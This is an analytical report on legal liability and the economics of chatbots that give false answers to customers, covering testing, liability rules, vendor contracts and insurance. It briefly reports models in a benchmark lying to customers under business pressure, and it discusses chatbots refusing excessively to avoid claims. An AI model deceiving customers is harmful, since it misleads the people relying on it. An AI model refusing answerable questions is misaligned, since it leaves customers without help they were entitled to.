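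The test should repeat each question, because models don't always give the same answer. In τ-Knowledge, the best success rate fell from about 25% to 13% when a model had to complete the same task all four times it tried. Real questions from old emails and calls probably test a model better than questions from a simulated customer. They should include awkward ones, such as a question from a customer who confidently states the wrong refund period.

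A chatbot that answers 100 typical questions without an error could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, the deployer would need about 300 answers without an error.

After launch, somebody has to read the model's conversations with customers. Complaints are a poor substitute because customers who trust a company are less likely to check what it tells them. In KnownLieBench, simulated customers who started with low trust detected 72% of the lies that models told under business pressure, while those who started with high trust detected 32%. These customers followed a designed script, so the exact figures don't apply to real people. A closed ticket isn't good evidence that a conversation went well either, because many successful runs in CXBench had hidden failures.

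A deployer that reads a random sample of 400 conversations a month would find a common error quickly, since a 3% error rate would produce about 12 examples. But if only one conversation in 1,000 contains the error, the sample would contain no examples of it about two times out of three. The deployer should therefore also search its logs for risky subjects, such as refunds, medical qualifications or pressure limits, and read more of those conversations. Neither method prevents the first false answer, but both can shorten the time before someone corrects it.

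### What developers and deployers can each fix

| Fault | What the developer can do | What the deployer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model guesses when it doesn't know | Train and score it to admit doubt | Choose a model that guesses less, and hand over when documents are silent |
| Documents are missing, outdated or contradictory | Very little | Correct them and give someone the job of keeping them current |
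| The model misapplies a correct document | Improve its reasoning | Simplify the policy, display exact text, check answers |
| The model accepts a customer's false claim | Stop rewarding agreement in training | Check the claim against company records |
| Instructions encourage misleading answers | Train the model to refuse to deceive customers | Change the instructions |
| Extra training on sales or satisfaction makes the model less accurate | Test for this before offering such training | Measure false claims as well as sales |

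A vendor may do much of the work listed in the deployer's column, particularly for a small business that can't change the chatbot's settings. But the vendor can't know that the business shortened its refund period last week unless somebody tells it.

Only developers can change how their models are trained, but deployers can choose which model to use, and in KnownLieBench the models differed enormously under the same business pressure. If a developer updates or withdraws a model, the deployer should run its tests again, because a prompt that kept one model accurate may not work on its successor.

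## How liability changes what deployers do

Automatic checks, up-to-date documents and staff who read the logs all cost money, and most of the benefit goes to customers. How much a deployer spends on them depends partly on how much a false answer costs it. That cost depends on the liability rule, how many customers file claims, and whether the deployer can pass the cost on to a vendor, developer or insurer.

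### One million conversations

Suppose a retailer's chatbot handles one million conversations a year. In 0.5% of them, it gives a false answer that matters to the customer's decision, and each of these answers costs the customer $200 on average. The 5,000 false answers cause $1 million of harm a year. The retailer could spend $150,000 a year on checks that cut the rate to 0.1% and prevent $800,000 of that harm.

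The checks cost far less than they save the retailer and its customers combined. They save the retailer itself much less if only 2% of the misled customers claim.

If the law doesn't attribute the chatbot's answers to the retailer, the retailer pays nothing for wrong answers, whether or not it buys checks to catch them. Its only reason to buy the checks is then something like the fear of losing customers.

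If the retailer is liable only for carelessness, it pays when it has skipped a reasonable precaution. Economists usually call a precaution reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents, so skipping these checks would be careless. The retailer owes $20,000 if it skips them and nothing if it runs them, because the remaining errors happen despite proper care.

If the retailer is liable for every false statement, it owes $20,000 without the checks and $4,000 with them.

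| Rule | Payouts without the checks | Payouts with the checks | Saving | Claim rate above which the checks pay for themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attribution | $0 | $0 | $0 | None |
| Liability for carelessness | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | 15% |
| Liability for every false statement | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 | 18.75% |

The 18.75% is the $150,000 cost divided by the $800,000 of harm prevented. Liability for carelessness gives the retailer slightly more reason to buy the checks, because a careful retailer avoids all payouts, not just most of them. But the table assumes that every claimant can prove carelessness. If only half can, the 15% becomes 30%. Proof is also hard to get, since a customer who has lost $200 can hardly afford an expert to examine the retailer's prompts and test records.

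The kind of liability also affects how much the retailer uses its chatbot. Even with the checks, each conversation causes an average of 20 cents of harm. Suppose the chatbot saves the retailer 15 cents per conversation compared with sending customers to an accurate help page that serves them equally well. A careful retailer that is liable only for carelessness pays none of the 20 cents, so it keeps the chatbot. If the retailer is liable for every false statement and every victim claims, it pays the full 20 cents and would switch to the help page. If only 2% claim, it pays less than half a cent per conversation and keeps the chatbot.

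### Why attribution alone may change little

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people misled by a chatbot make a claim, so the 2% rate is an assumption. A low rate is plausible because many people may never notice the error. *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) points out that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification. A customer who is wrongly told that her refund period has expired will probably close the chat without making a claim.

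If 20% of the victims discover the error and a tenth of those claim, the claim rate is 2%. For the rate to reach 18.75%, about 94% of those who discover the error would have to claim. Many won't think it worth the trouble. Moffatt spent about fifteen months pursuing a few hundred dollars from Air Canada.

The result would be much the same if the checks were a one-time expense. If a single payment of $150,000 bought five years of accuracy, the retailer would save $80,000 in payouts, still little more than half the price. The cost of handling each claim matters more. Even at $150,000 a year, the checks would pay for themselves if the 80 claims they prevent annually would each have cost the retailer an average of $1,875, including staff and lawyers. A company that fights every claim could easily spend that much. A company could instead avoid the expense by refunding anyone who complains, but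 this wouldn't help the 98% of affected customers who don't.

The same arithmetic affects which model a deployer chooses. Suppose a more honest model would halve the retailer's error rate but cost two cents more per conversation. Switching would prevent $500,000 of harm, but the retailer would pay $20,000 more for the model and save only $10,000 in payouts.

Rulings such as *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment remove a defense, which makes a claim more likely to succeed, but the retailer's other customers may still not know they have a claim.

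### Fines, collective actions and reputation

Since the checks cost $150,000 and save $16,000, something else has to be worth $134,000 to the retailer before it buys them.

An injunction could give a company reason to check its AI system's answers, because it doesn't depend on how many customers claim. A German consumer association needs only one misleading answer to seek an injunction, and a single fine for a later breach could exceed the cost of the checks. However, the order covers only particular statements. A retailer that must stop misstating its refund period has a reason to correct that answer, but no new reason to look for mistakes about delivery charges. It may also wait for a warning letter before checking, since signing an undertaking and paying the association's costs is cheap at that stage.

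Collective actions address low claim rates. If one action recovered the losses of half the victims, the retailer would owe $500,000 without the checks and $100,000 with them, so the checks would save $400,000, well over their cost. Collective actions work best when the errors are alike, as when 5,000 customers are told the same wrong refund period. If the customers' problems differ, each may need a separate inquiry. The retailer's logs could help, because they show who received which answer.

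Regulators can test a chatbot without waiting for complaints. A regulator who asked the retailer's chatbot 1,000 typical questions should find about five false answers, and could base a penalty on the estimated harm to all customers. But regulators have limited staff, so they will probably concentrate on large companies and serious harm.

Reputation can matter more than any payout if customers notice the errors, but it gives a company no reason to prevent errors that nobody discovers. The checks spare 4,000 people a false answer each year. If a fifth of them would otherwise have noticed the error and left, and each is worth $170 in future profit, the retailer gains $136,000, just enough to justify the checks. A company whose customers buy a sofa once a decade has less to lose than one that sells monthly subscriptions.

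### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to argue that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost.

Customers could catch the retailer's errors by checking every answer. Spending three minutes checking after each of the million conversations would take 50,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $1 million, as much as the harm itself, while the retailer could prevent most of the harm for $150,000. A customer can check more cheaply than the retailer only when she has information the retailer lacks, such as which printer she owns.

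*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes comparative negligence, which lets courts account for a customer's own carelessness. A court assigns each side a percentage of the blame, then reduces the award by the claimant's share or, in some places, awards nothing if the claimant is more to blame. If a court held a customer 60% responsible for her $200 loss, she would receive $80 under the first rule and nothing under the second.

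Juries may adjust the percentages of fault to avoid denying a victim compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault when AI causes harm, cites research by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half the blame on a victim where doing so would leave her with no compensation.

### Unwanted effects

A retailer that is liable for every false statement its chatbot makes has to pay for false answers but not for useless ones, so it might make the chatbot refuse too often, answering "please contact us" to avoid misstating anything. Suppose the chatbot refuses 100,000 questions a year and each refusal costs a customer $5 worth of time. That is $500,000 of harm that nobody can claim, which is more than the refusals save if they prevent only 1,000 false answers that would have caused $200,000 of harm.

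Refusals also cost the retailer money, though, because customers then phone its staff or shop elsewhere. Its payouts average two cents a conversation, far less than the cost of a phone call. Excessive caution is more likely when an error could lead to a large claim, as in medicine. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that a higher standard of care for specialized agents could discourage companies such as OpenAI and Google from building them at all. But in these fields, handing the question to a person is also more often the right choice for a chatbot.

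Some deployers may avoid monitoring their chatbots, because a company that knows about an error finds it harder to deny that it was careless or, in a fraud case, that it acted with scienter. This problem is worse when liability depends on fault. If a deployer must pay for every false statement regardless of what it knew, monitoring can't make it liable for anything new, although it may reveal thousands of customers it owes money.

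Courts can give companies less reason to stay ignorant of their AI systems' failures. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for dividing liability for AI agents, argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares a developer that ignores warning signs with the tugboat operator in an old negligence case, who had not acquired the means to learn about a danger. The developer is arguably in a weaker position because it already has the information. The same could apply to a deployer with a year of unread chat logs. A fault rule also gives companies a reason to keep records, since they may need to prove that they were careful. Ivy Liang advises AI providers in China to preserve incident logs and every version of their user warnings for this reason.

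A deployer is usually better off correcting its chatbot while a case is pending, even though the repair can help to prove that it controlled the chatbot, as Aesthetify's did. Otherwise the chatbot will keep giving an answer that the company now knows is false, and each repetition could bring another claim. The Hamm judges also had other evidence of Aesthetify's control, since the company had chosen to run the chatbot on its own website.

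The most troubling effect concerns errors in the company's favor. The retailer soon hears about overgenerous answers, because customers complain when they don't get what the chatbot promised, but a customer wrongly told that she is too late for a refund may never find out. Suppose refunds lost this way make up half of the $1 million of harm. The retailer keeps $500,000 that it owes and, at a 2% claim rate, pays back $10,000. The checks would cost it $150,000, plus $400,000 in refunds that customers would start to request, and would save only $16,000 in payouts.

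Ordinary damages can't correct this when only 2% of affected customers make a claim. A regulator could order the retailer to search its logs and repay everyone affected. Outsiders can find such errors by asking the chatbot about refunds. A manager who knows about the error and leaves it alone because it is profitable also risks something closer to a fraud claim.

Small firms might give up useful tools. Suppose a hairdresser's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a year, with the same error rate and average loss as the retailer's. It causes $10,000 of harm and leads to one $200 claim, so ordinary mistakes won't make her remove it. She has more reason to fear a single serious error, such as wrong advice about an allergy to hair dye. She couldn't justify $150,000 of checks, but a vendor serving 1,000 salons could build them for $150 per salon. Holding the hairdresser liable does little good unless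 the liability somehow passes to the vendor.

### What the contracts do

Deployers could in principle recover their losses from whoever supplied the model, but standard contracts make this difficult. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern businesses that build on its models, the deployer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and must warn users not to rely on factual assertions without independently checking them. Anthropic provides outputs "as is", without a warranty that they are accurate. Its indemnity, a promise to cover judgments against the deployer, applies only to claims about intellectual property. For most other claims between the two companies, liability can't exceed the fees the deployer paid in the previous twelve months.

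Both companies also require the deployer to indemnify them. Anthropic's indemnity covers third-party claims over data the deployer or its users supply, or over use that breaks certain of Anthropic's rules. The indemnity in OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 also covers any third-party claim related to the deployer's application. If a customer misled by a shop's chatbot sued OpenAI, the shop would therefore have to pay, and the twelve-month cap would not apply. OpenAI's *Service Terms* likewise make people who build a customized version of ChatGPT solely responsible, as between them and OpenAI, for output based on the content they supply.

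These terms aren't unusual. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from the contract-rating company TermScout to compare a sample of AI vendors' contracts with those for other online software. Vendors cap their liability in 88% of the AI contracts and 81% of the others. The difference is larger for warranties that the product will work as documented, which appear in 17% of the AI contracts and 42% of the others. Only a third of the AI contracts include an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

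The missing warranties probably matter more than the caps. If the retailer pays its developer five cents per conversation, a twelve-month cap would be $50,000, well above the retailer's $20,000 in payouts. The retailer still recovers nothing, because the developer never promised that the answers would be true. A large retailer may be able to negotiate an accuracy guarantee, especially with a vendor that also manages its documents, but the hairdresser will have to accept the standard terms.

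The customer can still sue either company, and these terms only determine which of them bears the cost.

### Insurance exclusions

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered AI errors because the policies didn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wordings in the United States, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. The last category normally includes defamation, so a company whose chatbot falsely accused a competitor could lose cover for the claim. The exclusion matters less for a claim over a lost refund, which general liability policies probably didn't cover anyway.

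A claim about a refund is more likely to fall under errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. In 2025 the American insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for these and certain other policies. The wording, reproduced in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, excludes claims over promises and representations "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent". It also excludes claims over inadequate AI policies or training, so good procedures don't get a deployer any more cover.

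It isn't clear how many businesses have lost cover. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might charge more for AI risks instead. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a claim may not be covered by any policy.

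Insurers worry less about isolated mistakes than about many that happen at once. Lyons (2026) gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that approves a whole production run and causes thousands of identical claims (*Arising Out of AI?*). According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. Chatbots create the same risk, because a bad update to one popular model could make thousands of deployers' chatbots give false answers in the same week.

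The startup Armilla sells specialist cover through the Lloyd's market in London, but its policies pay only if an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* gives the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The retailer's steady 0.5% error rate would never trigger a payment. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports that the cover would have applied to Air Canada if its chatbot had performed well below expectations, but nothing in *Moffatt* shows that it did.

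Such a policy could still make chatbots more honest, because Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and a deployer whose model does poorly may find cover expensive. Insurance at a flat price would have the opposite effect, since a careless deployer would pay no more than a careful one. Exclusions leave the deployer with the whole loss, which gives it more reason to be careful, but the loss may be more than a small firm can risk.

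### The case for developer liability

Only the developer can train a model to guess less, and one improvement helps every deployer. Suppose 1,000 retailers like the one in the example use the same model, and the developer could cut all their error rates to 0.1% by spending $5 million on training. That is $5,000 per retailer instead of $150,000. The developer can prevent these errors at the lowest cost, but standard contracts protect it from almost all the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of it will invest too little.

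Deployers' liability can still give the developer a reason to improve its model, because it affects what they will pay for it. If the developer trained the model to make fewer errors, each retailer would save $16,000 in payouts, so together they should be willing to pay up to $16 million for the improvement. But if the training cost $50 million, they wouldn't pay for it, even though it would prevent $800 million of harm. This incentive also works only if retailers can measure error rates and switch models.

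Making the developer liable wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because customers who don't notice an error won't sue the developer either. Customers who did sue would also have more to prove. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers strict liability a viable path for AI systems. But it notes that product liability for faulty designs has moved back towards negligence, so a claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Product liability also mainly covers injuries and damaged property, not lost refunds.

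*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors strict but limited liability for developers alone, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. By contrast, errors such as misstating a refund period are frequent, and each costs little. The deployer can often prevent them more easily, because the developer has never seen the refund policy. If the developer paid for all of them, deployers would have less reason to keep their documents current.

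The law could also divide liability. *Governing AI Agents* cites Buiten's argument that developers and users should share it because neither has complete control over an autonomous system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports that Colorado adopted a version of this in 2026 for discrimination claims over certain automated decisions. Developers and deployers there are each liable according to their share of the fault.

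Dividing fault between the deployer and the developer makes sense when a lost job or loan is at stake and both are in court. It would be a poor rule if a customer with a $200 claim had to work out whether the model or a document caused the error. It seems better for the deployer to pay her in full and then recover a share from the developer when the model was at fault. Under the standard contracts, deployers could rarely recover that share.

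### The case for limiting liability

The best-known judicial argument for limiting liability comes from the Hangzhou Internet Court, which rejected strict liability for a general-purpose assistant's false answer, partly out of concern for innovation. According to CTILS, the court also thought the provider couldn't technically review all the assistant's answers for accuracy. Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but not to ensure that every answer is true.

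Wu argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that calling AI "high-risk" isn't enough to justify strict liability, and that a fault rule lets courts consider in detail what each party did.

A deployer doesn't receive all the benefits of its chatbot, which is a better economic reason to limit liability than the general appeal to innovation. The retailer described earlier saves 15 cents per conversation, while its chatbot causes 20 cents of harm. If customers also gain 50 cents of convenience because they get an answer at midnight without waiting on the phone, the chatbot is worth having. But a retailer that had to pay for all the harm, and couldn't turn the convenience into extra sales, would remove it.

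Schneier and Sanders write that full liability could make some uses of AI unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors, and they are "OK with this outcome". They calculate that if Google's AI Overviews are wrong about 10% of the time, more than five trillion searches a year produce 16,000 false summaries every second. This assumes every search produces an Overview, so the real figure is probably lower. They would be happy to see Google forced to make such errors extremely rare.

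A company shouldn't profit from a chatbot merely because other people bear the cost of its mistakes. But full liability might lead the retailer to remove a chatbot that leaves customers better off overall. This is unlikely at a 2% claim rate, because the retailer pays for so little of the harm. It would become a real concern if collective actions or automatic refunds made deployers pay for nearly all of it.

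The Hangzhou court also left room for stricter duties, describing the duty of care as "dynamically adjustable", with higher technical requirements for services in fields such as health care and psychological counseling. As checks become cheaper, a provider that skips them should find it harder to show that it was careful. Reviewing answers is also much more feasible for a retailer, at least when the answers concern its own policies.
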